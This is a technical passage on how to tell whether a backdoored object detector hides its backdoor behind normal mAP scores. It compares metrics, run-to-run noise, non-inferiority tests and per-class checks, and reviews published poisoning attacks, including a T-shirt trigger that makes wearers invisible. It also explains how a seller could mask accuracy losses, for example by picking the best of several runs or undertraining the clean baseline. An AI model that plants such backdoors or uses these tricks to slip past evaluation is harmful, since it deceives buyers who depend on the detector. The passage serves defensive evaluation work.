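mAP gives every class the same weight, however many objects the class contains. COCO has 80 classes, so if one class's AP falls from perfect to zero, mAP falls by only 1.25 percentage points. When Chan and colleagues put their disappearance trigger on the people in COCO's test images, AP for "person" was 45.6 points lower than on clean images, but mAP was only 0.8 points lower. Evaluators should therefore ask for the AP of each class as well as the mean.

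When computing mAP, the code by Dollár and Lin skips any class that has no true objects in the test set. If a buyer's test pictures contain no people, a detector could report pedestrians in every picture without affecting mAP.

The three scores also constrain one another, because a stricter threshold almost never raises AP. The ten-threshold average is usually slightly below mAP@0.75, as it is for 24 of the 25 detectors in Liu and colleagues' main results. The exception has an mAP@0.75 of 53.8 and an average of 56.9, which is possible but looks like an error in the table.

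### What each score can register

A backdoor stays dormant without its trigger, so scores on trigger-free images can measure only the damage that planting it did to ordinary detection. The damaged detector can miss objects, assign wrong classes or draw badly fitting boxes, and how much each error affects the score depends on the IoU threshold.

The example shows this if its five boxes stand for a damaged detector. Suppose that a clean detector produces the same list, except that boxes 2 and 5 fit better, with an IoU of 0.86 and 0.81. Suppose also that a third detector has these tighter boxes but misses the second object completely. With all-point interpolation, their scores are:

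| Detector | AP@0.5 | AP@0.75 | AP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.705 |
| Misses one object | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.488 |
| Finds every object, but two boxes are loose | 0.900 | 0.375 | 0.480 |

A missed object lowers AP@0.5 and AP@0.75 by the same amount, while loose boxes lower only AP@0.75. The ten-threshold average falls by almost the same amount in both cases, so a buyer who sees only the average cannot tell whether a detector misses objects or draws loose boxes.

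Predicting the wrong class for an object has the same effect on its true class as missing it, and also adds a false positive to the predicted class. How much the false positive lowers that class's AP depends on the detector's confidence in it. If the class has four objects and the detector finds them all, one false positive ranked above them by confidence lowers AP from 1.00 to 0.80, while one ranked below them leaves AP unchanged.

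When Liu and colleagues used a trigger too weak for the detector to learn, the detector classified only 40% to 60% of objects in clean images correctly, against more than 90% for a clean detector. They think it linked the false training labels to ordinary image features instead of the trigger. Mislabelling this severe should be obvious at any IoU threshold, including 0.5.

Poisoned training could also make a detector's boxes fit less closely without making it miss objects. The false boxes in the generation attack by Chan and colleagues all have the same size and do not follow the outline of any object. Training on many such boxes might make the detector's other boxes less accurate. Their evaluation could not have shown this, because they report mAP only at a threshold of 0.5. Any claim of concealment supported by mAP@0.5 alone has the same limit, because this metric tests whether the detector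 still finds and names objects but hardly tests whether it still locates them well.

However, mAP@0.75 can also fall without a backdoor, because a shorter training run, smaller input images or a different random seed can make the predicted boxes fit objects less tightly. The buyer can see from the score which kind of error has increased, but not why.

### Scores that do not belong side by side

The same detector can have very different mAP scores depending on the IoU threshold. Liu and colleagues' clean detector has an mAP of 72.2 at 0.5, 57.0 at 0.75 and 53.8 averaged over the ten thresholds. If a seller quotes the first figure and the buyer measures the third, the gap of more than 18 points is not evidence of tampering.

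Interpolation has a smaller effect, but the differences that matter in this field are also small. In the five-box example, switching from all points to eleven points raises AP@0.75 by 3.4 percentage points. That is more than the average loss of about two points in mAP@0.5 that Liu and colleagues report for their attack. Using the eleven-point rule for the backdoored detector and all points for the clean one could therefore hide a real loss.

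Scores from different datasets are even less comparable. Chan and colleagues planted the same generation backdoor in the same type of detector and measured an mAP@0.5 of 69.6 on VOC2007 and 38.6 on COCO. The gap reflects differences between the datasets rather than the backdoor. COCO has four times as many classes and, as they note, many small objects, where an error of a few pixels is enough to put a predicted box below the IoU threshold.

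Even with identical pictures and rules, AP depends on how common a class is. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the objects in a class and adds ten false boxes over the whole test set. With 100 true objects, its precision is 80/90, or 0.89. With ten, it is 8/18, or 0.44, although the detector finds the same share of objects and raises the same number of false alarms. Everingham and colleagues regard this as a problem for comparing AP across classes and propose a normalised version that corrects for it. A buyer therefore cannot check an AP for "person" measured on quiet rural roads against a seller's figure from city streets.

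It is safest to run both detectors on the same files with the same program, and to publish the dataset version, thresholds, interpolation rule and any limit on the number of boxes along with the scores. For COCO, the maintainers of the official Python package promise on PyPI's *pycocotools* page to change its behaviour only to fix bugs, so results from different years should be comparable. The scale also needs stating, because Detectron2 reports COCO scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, and a reader who does not know which scale a paper uses could read a drop of 0.5 as either half a point or half the entire range.

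## Comparing the suspect detector with a clean one

Running both detectors on the same files with the same program rules out differences that come from the scoring. Their scores can still differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, since one detector may have trained for longer, started from better weights or had a luckier training run. The evaluator therefore needs to know how a comparable clean detector would have scored, how much that score varies by chance, and how large a drop in score the buyer would accept.

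### Choosing the clean detector

An ideal clean detector differs from the suspect one only in that its training data wasn't poisoned. Both start from the same weights and train on the same pictures for the same number of epochs (passes through the data), but the clean detector gets the original pixels and labels.

The starting point alone can change the verdict. Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, attacked detectors that look for whatever objects a text prompt names. Their attacker adapts one such model, Grounding DINO, to a customer's pictures. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the attacker trains a small set of extra inputs to its image and text branches, which carry both the adaptation and the backdoor. On a small dataset of vehicles, the backdoored detector had an mAP@0.5:0.95 of 64.9. Whether that is a gain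 or a loss depends on the clean detector:

| Clean detector | Its mAP | Apparent effect of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not adapted | 61.5 | +3.4 |
| Adapted through the image branch only | 64.0 | +0.9 |
| Adapted through the text branch only | 66.8 | −1.9 |

The fairest comparison would be with a clean model adapted through both branches, but the main results do not include one. Raj and Arora instead require the backdoored detector to beat the original model, which is an easy test because adaptation alone raises the score. On aerial drone pictures, the original model scored 15.1 and the backdoored one scored 46.0, so a backdoor could have cancelled nearly all the benefit of adaptation and still passed.

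Attackers often take a finished detector and train it further on poisoned data. If the evaluator compares the result with the original detector, the difference in score includes the effects of both the backdoor and the extra epochs, which can raise or lower the score on their own. The evaluator should therefore train the clean detector for the same number of extra epochs on clean data.

High poisoning rates complicate the choice of training data for the clean detector. The disappearance attacks by Liu and colleagues poison 70% of the pictures, which leaves the suspect detector with far fewer correct labels. Comparing it with a detector trained on clean versions of all the pictures gives the total loss of accuracy, which is what a buyer would notice. A second clean detector, trained only on the 30% that were not poisoned, would show how much of that loss comes from having fewer correctly labelled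 pictures.

The final versions of the suspect and clean detectors must also be chosen by the same rule. Developers usually save several versions during training, or train several times, and keep the one with the best score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of five runs will score about 0.6 points above the average run. An attacker who compares the best of five backdoored detectors with a single clean one can therefore hide a loss of that size, even if every score is measured honestly.

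An undertrained clean detector would hide a much larger loss. The risk is greater when the seller supplies both detectors, because a dishonest seller can lower the standard by stopping the clean detector's training early.

### How much scores vary between runs

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the pictures and which of them the program flips or crops. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and changing it gives a slightly different detector.

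On COCO, the variation is usually small. In *Order Matters* (2026), which trained four detectors with three seeds each, the standard deviation of mAP@0.5:0.95 was between 0.06 and 0.15 points, and no two runs of the same detector differed by more than 0.3. In *Stranger Things* (2026), the standard deviation for Grounding DINO was at most 0.1, but the two runs shared the first eight of their twelve epochs, so this probably understates the variation between complete runs.

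Scores can be noisier on more specialised datasets. For a detector of small objects in satellite and aerial images, *ScopeMamba-YOLO* (2026) reports mAP@0.5 scores of 50.5, 50.0 and 49.8 from three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.34. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.69 over five seeds for a small YOLO model. Scores vary far more when a model is adapted with only a few examples. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), three runs on the same lacrosse pictures scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2.

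Three runs may not be enough to measure the variation. In the grape study, the standard deviation of AP for medium-sized objects was 0.3 over the first three seeds (37.9, 38.2 and 38.5). It rose to 2.5 when two more seeds gave 32.6 and 35.9.

An evaluator also cannot safely use a standard deviation measured on a different architecture. In *LUMA* (2026), one of five models had a standard deviation of 0.89 points on COCO, while the other four were between 0.13 and 0.15. These results are for segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel) and use a different score.

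*LUMA* also gives a way to judge two single runs, which is all that most attack papers offer. If the standard deviation of one run is $\sigma$, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. It will exceed

$$1.96\times\sqrt2\times\sigma\approx2.8\,\sigma$$

in only about 5% of cases. With the COCO figure of about 0.1, a gap of more than 0.3 points is therefore unlikely to be chance. With 0.34 the limit is 0.9 points, and with 0.69 it is 1.9.

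The choice of test pictures also adds random variation to a detector's score. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the usual way to estimate this variation, bootstrapping, which the PASCAL VOC organisers also used. From a test set of $N$ pictures, a program draws $N$ at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on that draw, then repeats this many times. The spread of the scores shows how much they depend on which pictures were chosen. To compare two detectors, the evaluator should score both on each draw and record the difference, because a draw with many hard pictures lowers both scores.

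Bootstrapping needs only one detector of each kind, so a buyer can do it with little compute. But because it treats both detectors as fixed, a narrow bootstrap interval can show only that this backdoored detector scores lower than this clean one on pictures of this kind. Finding out whether the backdoor or an unlucky seed is responsible requires training detectors of each kind repeatedly with different seeds.

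### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A finding of "no significant difference" in an ordinary significance test does not by itself show that a backdoor is concealed. The test assumes that the two methods are equally good and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it strongly enough, which rarely happens with few runs or noisy scores. Researchers who collect less evidence are therefore more likely to find no significant difference, even if the backdoor does real damage.

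Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. To apply such a test here, the evaluator first sets a margin $\delta$, the largest acceptable loss in performance relative to the clean detector. The test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true loss is at least $\delta$, and the suspect detector passes only if the data rule this out.

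For $n$ training runs of each kind, let $L$ be the average clean mAP minus the average backdoored mAP, and let $s_c$ and $s_b$ be the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. The standard error of $L$ and the upper limit on the true loss are

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_c^2+s_b^2}{n}},\qquad U=L+t\times SE$$

and the backdoored method passes if $U<\delta$. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom. At the usual 5% error rate, it is 2.13 for three runs of each kind and 1.86 for five.

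Suppose the evaluator has set a margin of 1.0 point. Two invented experiments show how the tests can disagree:

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 50.9, 49.6, 50.7 | 50.3, 50.5, 50.4, 50.2, 50.6 |
| Backdoored mAP | 50.1, 48.5, 49.0 | 49.9, 49.6, 50.1, 49.7, 49.7 |
| Average loss | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Standard error | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 90% interval for the true loss | −0.1 to 2.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
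| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Loss shown to be below 1.0? | No | Yes |

In experiment A, the backdoored detectors lost 1.2 points on average, and the true loss could be as high as 2.5, yet a paper could truthfully report no significant difference. In experiment B, the backdoor almost certainly caused some loss, but the evaluator can be confident that it is less than a point.

An equivalence test adds a limit in the other direction by requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$, so a backdoored detector that scores much higher than the clean one also fails. Experiment B passes this test too. The upper limit is enough for a buyer who cares only about performance, but a researcher who claims that the two detectors cannot be told apart by mAP needs both limits, because an unexplained improvement would also reveal a difference.

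The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary between runs. The table shows how much the test adds to the observed loss to get the upper limit, assuming that clean and backdoored runs vary equally.

| Runs of each kind | Standard deviation 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

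If results were as noisy as in the grape study, then with three backdoored and three clean runs, the backdoored method would have to score at least 0.2 points higher than the clean one to pass a one-point test. On COCO, three runs of each would usually be enough.

Two papers on ordinary detectors come close to this practice. *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026) pools the variation over two sets of three runs on drone images, finds a standard deviation of 0.09 points, and treats 0.15 points as the smallest difference worth arguing for. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) trains a baseline and a modified detector with each of three seeds, takes the difference for each seed, and puts a 95% interval on the average difference. With only three differences, the multiplier on the standard error is 4.30, so if the differences had a standard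 deviation of 0.5 points, the interval would extend 1.2 points on either side of the average. Both papers look for a difference and so need no margin, but the same intervals would serve for a non-inferiority test.

### Setting the margin

The evaluator should set the margin before seeing any scores, so that they aren't tempted to accept whatever loss appears. The margin should reflect how the buyer will use the detector, not how noisy the training is. If scores vary by two points between training runs, a two-point loss is hard to measure, but it does just as much harm.

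An evaluator who allows "a loss of at most 10%" has to say whether that means 10% of the clean detector's score or ten percentage points, and at which IoU threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the detectors by Liu and colleagues scores 7.8 points below the clean detector's 72.2. This is a relative loss of 10.8%, so the detector fails a relative limit but passes one set in points. At 0.75 it loses 10.05 points and fails both.

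Important classes need their own margins, since mAP can hide a large loss in one class. If the buyer requires the detector to pass separate non-inferiority tests for both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the tests need no correction for multiple testing, because each added test makes it harder for a damaged detector to pass by chance. Each added test also makes a harmless detector more likely to fail, especially on rare classes. In the grape study, scores for the class with the fewest test objects varied most between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.6% of their average.

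### One suspect detector, and perhaps no clean one

The tests above suit a researcher who can repeat the attack. A buyer has a single suspect detector and cannot train it again. If the buyer can train several clean ones, the natural check is whether the suspect's score is unusually low for a clean run. With $n$ clean runs that have an average of $\bar m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, about 95% of further clean runs should score above

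$$\bar m-t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac1n}$$

where $t$ now has $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For the five clean runs in experiment B, the limit is 50.4 − 2.13 × 0.158 × 1.095 = 50.0. A suspect detector with an mAP of 49.8 would fall below it.

The same detector would be well within a one-point margin. A buyer who only checks whether it is good enough would accept it, but one who checks whether it looks like an ordinary clean run would want an explanation. A backdoor concealed from one of these buyers is therefore not necessarily concealed from the other. The second buyer's suspicion might still be unfounded, since different settings or a different starting point could also explain the gap.

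Many buyers cannot do either check, because they bought a detector to avoid training one. Chan and colleagues criticise an earlier defence for assuming access to a clean model or a clean dataset, which they consider a strong assumption. Buyers who have neither can use several substitutes for a clean detector, but all of them are weaker.

A public dataset may have a published score for the same architecture. Using that score costs nothing, but the published detector may have had a different training schedule or image size. For private data, the buyer can take a public detector from a trusted source and adapt it to a few hundred of their own pictures. Its score shows roughly what is achievable, but a difference of a few points from the suspect detector would mean little. The same is true of a second detector bought from an unrelated supplier.

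Without any of these, the buyer can only check the detector against a minimum score. A backdoored detector can then perform worse than a clean one and still pass. If a skilled attacker uses a better architecture, the backdoor may lower the score by many points without taking it below the minimum.

### Losses in published attacks

Few attack papers meet these standards. Chan and colleagues, Dunnett and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all compare clean and backdoored detectors, but none of them reports training the same backdoored detector more than once, giving an interval for the drop in score, or setting a margin beforehand. Their scores still show that the size of this drop varies widely.

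Chan and colleagues compared mAP@0.5 and the AP of the target class, "person". The second score is useful because a detector that has learned to detect people where there are none may lose accuracy mostly in that class. They report a loss of less than 10% for all four effects, but don't explain whether this is relative or in points, or why it should count as small. For a clean detector with an mAP of 40, a 10% limit would allow a loss of up to 4 points if it is relative and up to 10 if it is in points.

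Their backdoored detectors also differ considerably from one another. On clean VOC2007 images, these were the scores:

| Effect of the backdoor | Faster R-CNN, mAP@0.5 | YOLOv3, mAP@0.5 | YOLOv3, AP for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 69.6 | 78.7 | 83.4 |
| Regional misclassification | 67.2 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Global misclassification | 66.4 | 73.2 | 78.5 |

The global misclassification backdoor lowered YOLOv3's clean mAP by at least 5.5 points, unless the generation backdoor raised it. Gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. When Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN again with triggers in random places, its clean mAP changed by at most 0.3 points for each of the three effects they tested. But when they changed the target class from "person" to "sheep", the global misclassification detector's clean mAP fell from 66.4 to 63.0, while the scores for the other effects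 stayed within half a point. A result for one effect and target class may therefore not hold for others.

Dunnett and colleagues used the stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 and tested several attacks on the same three architectures. FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a transformer-based successor to DETR. These are their scores on clean COCO images:

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
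| None (clean detector) | 39.2 | 37.0 | 50.4 |
| Disappearance, Dunnett and colleagues | 37.99 | 36.07 | 44.43 |
| Disappearance, boxes shrunk to zero size | 37.59 | 20.41 | 41.58 |
| Disappearance, boxes deleted | 37.34 | 36.55 | 38.01 |
| Disappearance, clean-label | 35.27 | 35.69 | 44.09 |
| Disappearance, clean-label with patches of random size | 35.52 | 35.06 | 38.49 |
| Misclassification, Dunnett and colleagues | 38.19 | 36.22 | 44.69 |
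| Misclassification, Chan and colleagues | 36.09 | 35.00 | 46.08 |

The drop from 37.0 to 20.41 came from an attack that Luo and colleagues published in 2023, which sets the width and height of the poisoned boxes to zero. A buyer who knew roughly what to expect from Faster R-CNN would reject such a detector. When Dunnett and colleagues deleted the boxes instead, the score was 36.55. A small change in how the attacker falsifies the labels can therefore determine whether the detector is ruined or looks nearly normal.

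Dunnett and colleagues conclude that their attack keeps clean performance without a disproportionate loss. That is reasonable for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, which lost about a point each, but DINO lost 6.0 points, or 12% of its score, to their disappearance attack. They judge this loss mainly against rival attacks, some of which did worse. Without those attacks, a buyer can only compare the detector with what they know of a clean DINO's performance, and six points is about forty times the largest standard deviation in *Order Matters*.

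The backdoor may not have caused the whole drop. All seven backdoored DINO detectors lost more than four points, even though the attacks work in very different ways. Dunnett and colleagues made their own backdoored detectors by training public ones further at a lower learning rate, and the clean scores seem to come from the public detectors without that extra training. If further training on clean COCO images also lowers DINO's score, part of the six-point drop would not be due to the backdoor. One run that gave the public DINO detector the same extra training on clean images would have shown whether it does.

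Their paper also argues theoretically that the attack leaves predictions on clean images unchanged to a first approximation. The argument assumes that the network's features for triggers are uncorrelated with those for ordinary objects, and that the attack changes only the final, linear layer, but in the experiments the attack trains the whole detector. The results for DINO suggest that these assumptions can fail badly in practice, or that something else in the training lowers the score.

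The same researchers also attacked detectors trained on a dataset of traffic signs. In all sixteen combinations of architecture, effect and trigger placement, the backdoored detectors scored 1.3 to 6.1 points lower than the clean ones. These differences also combine the influence of the backdoor with that of extra training, because the attack continued training the finished clean detector.

Differences of a point or two within the traffic-sign results may be noise. The dataset has only about 2,500 training pictures, and under the disappearance attack, the clean mAP of FCOS was 54.8 with a blue square as the trigger and 57.8 with a yellow one. The colour may have caused this difference, but two runs with the same colour might differ as much.

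### An average over six backdoors

Of the three papers, Liu and colleagues' has the most informative results because it reports clean-image scores at three settings. They trained one detector for each of six attack goals, all with the mug as the trigger. The figures in brackets are the changes from the clean detector's scores.

| Effect of the backdoor | mAP@0.5 | mAP@0.75 | mAP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
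| None (clean detector) | 72.24 | 57.02 | 53.75 |
| Every object becomes a "person" | 70.19 (−2.05) | 54.82 (−2.20) | 53.95 (+0.20) |
| Every object gets the next class in the list | 70.04 (−2.20) | 53.83 (−3.19) | 56.94 (+3.19) |
| Objects of a chosen class appear | 72.15 (−0.09) | 57.08 (+0.06) | 53.82 (+0.07) |
| Objects of random classes appear | 64.44 (−7.80) | 46.97 (−10.05) | 44.82 (−8.93) |
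| One class disappears | 71.71 (−0.53) | 55.46 (−1.56) | 52.03 (−1.72) |
| All objects disappear | 71.12 (−1.12) | 54.66 (−2.36) | 51.62 (−2.13) |
| Average change | −2.30 | −3.22 | −1.55 |

Liu and colleagues report average losses of 2.0, 3.0 and 1.7 points in the text, which differ slightly from what their table implies. They conclude that the attack preserves normal performance.

An attacker delivers one detector with one backdoor, so an average over attack goals does not describe what any buyer would see. The detector that generates objects of random classes accounts for more than half of the total loss at an IoU of 0.5, and the other five lose an average of 1.2 points at that threshold. The reported average therefore overstates the damage from those five backdoors and makes the sixth look acceptable, even though that detector loses 8 to 10 points.

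Averaging also makes the attack look better than it should beside older ones. Liu and colleagues report that three earlier attacks lowered mAP by 4 to 5 points on average, against 2 to 3 for theirs, but the earlier attacks differ greatly. At an IoU of 0.5, the stripes lowered mAP by 8.5 points on average and the blended cat by 4.0. A simple patch in a fixed corner lowered it by only 1.2, about half as much as the mug, and it also did less damage than the mug at 0.75 (1.6 points against 3.2). The patch is weaker in other ways, since it rarely works except where it appeared in training, but it is better concealed from a buyer who looks at mAP.

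In the same comparison, a backdoor that used the corner patch to generate objects of random classes lowered the score by just 0.7 points at an IoU of 0.5, so this goal need not ruin a detector. The damaged detector may have suffered because random labels are harder to combine with a trigger that appears anywhere, in many sizes and from many angles. The damage could also have come from a bad training run, and repeating the training is the only way to find out.

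### Two scores that look wrong

The detector that shifts every class to the next one has an mAP@0.5:0.95 of 56.94, 3.2 points higher than the clean detector's, although it scores lower at both single thresholds. This is the score that looked like an error next to the detector's mAP@0.75 of 53.83. Even if its mAP had stayed at 70.04 for every threshold up to 0.70, it would still have to average 41 over the four strictest thresholds, from 0.80 to 0.95. That is hard to believe, because scores usually fall steeply towards 0.95.

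A misprint is more likely. In most rows of the table, mAP@0.5:0.95 is about three points below mAP@0.75. The detector's scores would show the same gap if the two were swapped, or if 56.94 were changed to 50.94. No correction seems to have been published.

The score of 53.95 for the detector backdoored to label every object a "person" is also doubtful, since it is less than a point below that detector's mAP@0.75. Liu and colleagues trained the same backdoor with "bottle" and "motorbike" as the target class. Those detectors scored 50.79 and 52.06, with the usual gap between the score and mAP@0.75.

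These two entries affect the conclusion. If both scores were three points below the corresponding mAP@0.75, the average loss over the ten thresholds would be 2.9 points instead of 1.6. The average in the text, 1.7, is close to 1.6, so Liu and colleagues probably included the doubtful scores in it.

It is also unclear which dataset the paper used. The paper names COCO, but its class names "aeroplane" and "motorbike" are the ones PASCAL VOC uses, while COCO uses "airplane" and "motorcycle". Readers need to know the dataset to check the clean detector against published results. They also need it to interpret a drop in mAP, because each class counts four times as much in VOC's mAP as in COCO's.

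### What the stricter thresholds add

The scores at 0.5 and 0.75 look consistent, and five of the six backdoors lowered the score more at 0.75 than at 0.5. The difference is largest, relative to the drop at 0.5, for the two disappearance backdoors. The one that removes a single class lowered the score by 0.5 points at 0.5 and 1.6 points at 0.75, and the one that removes everything lowered it by 1.1 and 2.4 points.

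Missed objects lower both scores about equally, so the larger drop at 0.75 suggests that these detectors still find most objects in clean images but draw less accurate boxes around them. Training a detector to ignore real objects may well make its boxes less accurate, but a single run per goal is not enough to establish this.

The choice of threshold changes which detectors a buyer with a fixed margin would accept. If the buyer allows a loss of one mAP point and takes the scores at face value, two of the six detectors pass at 0.5: the one that generates objects of a chosen class and the one that makes a single class disappear. At 0.75, only the object-generating detector passes. Its mAP is within 0.1 points of the clean detector's at all three settings, and its backdoor worked in every triggered test image when the mug was in its default position.

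## Looking for differences that the score does not register

That detector would pass almost any margin for mAP but could behave differently from a clean detector on clean images. mAP averages over classes and depends only on how the detector ranks its boxes, so some harmful changes barely affect it. If the trigger is an everyday object or scene, it may already be in the test images, where the backdoor's effect is mixed with ordinary errors.

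### One class in the average

Suppose AP for "person" falls by 20 points and no other class changes. With the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, mAP falls by 1 point. With COCO's 80 classes it falls by 0.25 points, less than the 0.3 points that can separate two training runs of the same clean detector. An average gain of 0.25 points in the other 79 classes would cancel the loss.

The AP of each class, which the program has to calculate anyway, would reveal the loss, but it is much less reliable for rare classes. Voxel51's tutorial *Fine-tune YOLOv8 models for custom use cases with the help of FiftyOne* lists 11,573 people in COCO's 5,000 validation images, which have only 75 labelled stop signs. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), which tested how AP responds to simulated errors, found that the standard error of AP exceeds 10 points when there are five or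 fewer true objects. A single swap in the ranking can then move AP by more than 20 points. The evaluator should check how much a rare class's AP varies between clean detectors before treating a drop as suspicious.

COCO's code also reports AP separately for small objects (under 32 × 32 pixels in area), medium ones (up to 96 × 96) and large ones. A detector that has become worse at finding distant pedestrians may show a clear loss only in the AP for small objects.

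The labels are least complete for small objects. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel COCO's validation images, and the number of objects rose from 36,781 to 51,487. The original labels lacked 16,219 of the objects in the new ones, but only 2,685 of these were at least 40 pixels tall and clearly identifiable. Some of a detector's "false" detections are therefore real objects that nobody labelled. This matters less when an evaluator compares two detectors on the same labels, and Penquitt and colleagues found that relabelling left the ranking of detectors largely unchanged. But an evaluator who finds extra false detections in the suspect detector's output should look at the images before concluding that it detects objects that aren't there.

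### False boxes at the bottom of the ranking

Even the AP of a single class leaves out some errors. Suppose a class has 1,000 objects, and a detector finds 750 of them with no false boxes. Its AP is 0.75. If another detector finds the same 750 but also returns 500 false boxes, its AP depends on where those boxes rank by confidence:

| Position of the 500 false boxes | AP |
|---|---|
| Below all 750 true detections | 0.75 |
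| Above the last 50 true detections | 0.73 |
| Above all 750 true detections | 0.45 |

In the first row, the false boxes come after the last true detection, when recall can no longer rise, so they don't change the area under the curve. The kidney study's simulations gave the same result.

In practice, a few true detections usually have very low confidence, so the second row is more realistic than the first. A loss of two points in one class would still lower COCO's mAP by only 0.025 points. But the 500 false boxes could be a serious problem for an operator if their confidence is high enough for the system to display them.

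### Errors at the working cut-off

A deployed system discards boxes below some confidence, such as 0.25 or 0.5. This cut-off does not affect AP, which depends only on the order of the confidences. If poisoned training halved the confidence of every box, AP would stay the same. But a pedestrian the clean detector reported at 0.92 would now get 0.46, and a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would not report them.

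By default, Ultralytics' YOLOv5 evaluation script includes every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, so the evaluator has to count errors separately at the confidence cut-off used in practice.

Voxel51's tutorial gives such a count for YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, by comparing its boxes on COCO's validation images with the labels. For people, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.68. The detector missed about 3,700 people and produced about 1,400 boxes that matched no labeled person. For books, recall was only 0.12. An ordinary detector makes this many errors, so a suspect one should be judged by how many more it makes.

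The choice of test images also affects the count. Over the whole validation set, the tutorial's precision for birds was 0.79, but in the 125 images with a labelled bird it was 0.87. Recall was 0.39 both times. The difference comes from about 20 false bird detections in images without labelled birds. An evaluator who tests each class only on images that contain it will miss false detections in other images, which are what a generation backdoor would produce.

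If the buyer has not yet chosen a cut-off, a validation set can supply one. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents at beaches, picks the cut-off that gives the highest $F_2$ score:

$$F_2=\frac{5\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{4\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An F-score that weights recall above precision suits a task where a miss is worse than a false alarm. The evaluator should first run both detectors at the confidence cut-off chosen for the clean one, which shows how the suspect detector would behave as a replacement in an existing system. The evaluator should then choose a separate cut-off for the suspect detector. If its extra misses disappear, it still recognises the objects but with lower confidence.

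A calibration check measures such shifts directly. Of all the boxes with a confidence near 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The evaluator sorts the boxes into bins by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{precision}_b-\text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of boxes in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and the other two terms are averages within the bin. With halved scores, boxes with a confidence of 0.4 might be correct 80% of the time, a gap of 40 points. Ordinary detectors are often badly calibrated too, so the error means little until the evaluator compares it with a clean detector's.

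Another option is the Localization-Recall-Precision (LRP) error, which has separate components for badly placed boxes, missed objects and false detections (*UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation*, 2024). Unlike the ten-threshold average, these components show which kind of error has increased.

### Comparing two detectors image by image

Two detectors can have identical recall and still miss different people, so the evaluator should also match their outputs object by object.

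Let $b$ be the number of labelled people whom only the clean detector finds, and $c$ the number whom only the suspect detector finds. If neither is better, the two numbers should be about equal, and

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

should rarely be above 2 or below −2. Suppose $b$ is 450 and $c$ is 300. Then $z$ is 5.5, far more than chance would explain. The suspect detector has lost a net 150 people, which is only 1.3% of the people in COCO's validation set, and mAP would fall by about 0.02 points.

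A large $z$ doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Two clean detectors from different training runs can also differ in quality, and errors in the same picture are not independent. The evaluator should compare two clean detectors in the same way to see how much disagreement is normal.

The evaluator can learn more from the pictures than from the statistic. A person can look through 450 cropped images in under an hour and will probably notice if a third of them show the same object or situation. The same method finds reports of objects that are not there if the evaluator lists the boxes that only the suspect detector returns. It also works on unlabelled video from the buyer's own cameras, because the evaluator only has to inspect the frames where the detectors disagree.

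### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

These checks can reveal the backdoor's intended effect only if the test images contain the trigger. Ordinary photographs might contain a natural trigger, such as a piece of clothing, but they will not contain a computer-generated chessboard patch.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50, as the trigger. They filmed volunteers in various shirts and labelled everyone except the person in the blue one. They added about 500 of these pictures to roughly 14,000 from PASCAL VOC. Detectors trained on the mixture usually failed to detect anyone wearing the shirt. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, reported the same clean scores along with further tests.

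The first paper calls it infeasible to detect the backdoor with a validation set alone, and the second calls it impossible. Unlike most attack papers, both papers report AP for all 20 classes as well as mAP@0.5. The table shows the differences between the backdoored and clean detectors. CenterNet is a one-stage detector that does not use anchors.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Backdoored mAP | Change for "person" | Largest loss in any class | Largest gain in any class |
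|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.19 | 86.14 | −0.50 | Aeroplane, −3.26 | Horse, +2.70 |
| YOLOv4 | 85.15 | 86.29 | +0.11 | Sheep, −2.75 | Cow, +5.48 |
| CenterNet | 76.50 | 76.53 | +0.80 | Potted plant, −4.71 | Motorbike, +3.65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.81 | 79.78 | +1.14 | Sofa, −2.11 | Sheep, +4.42 |

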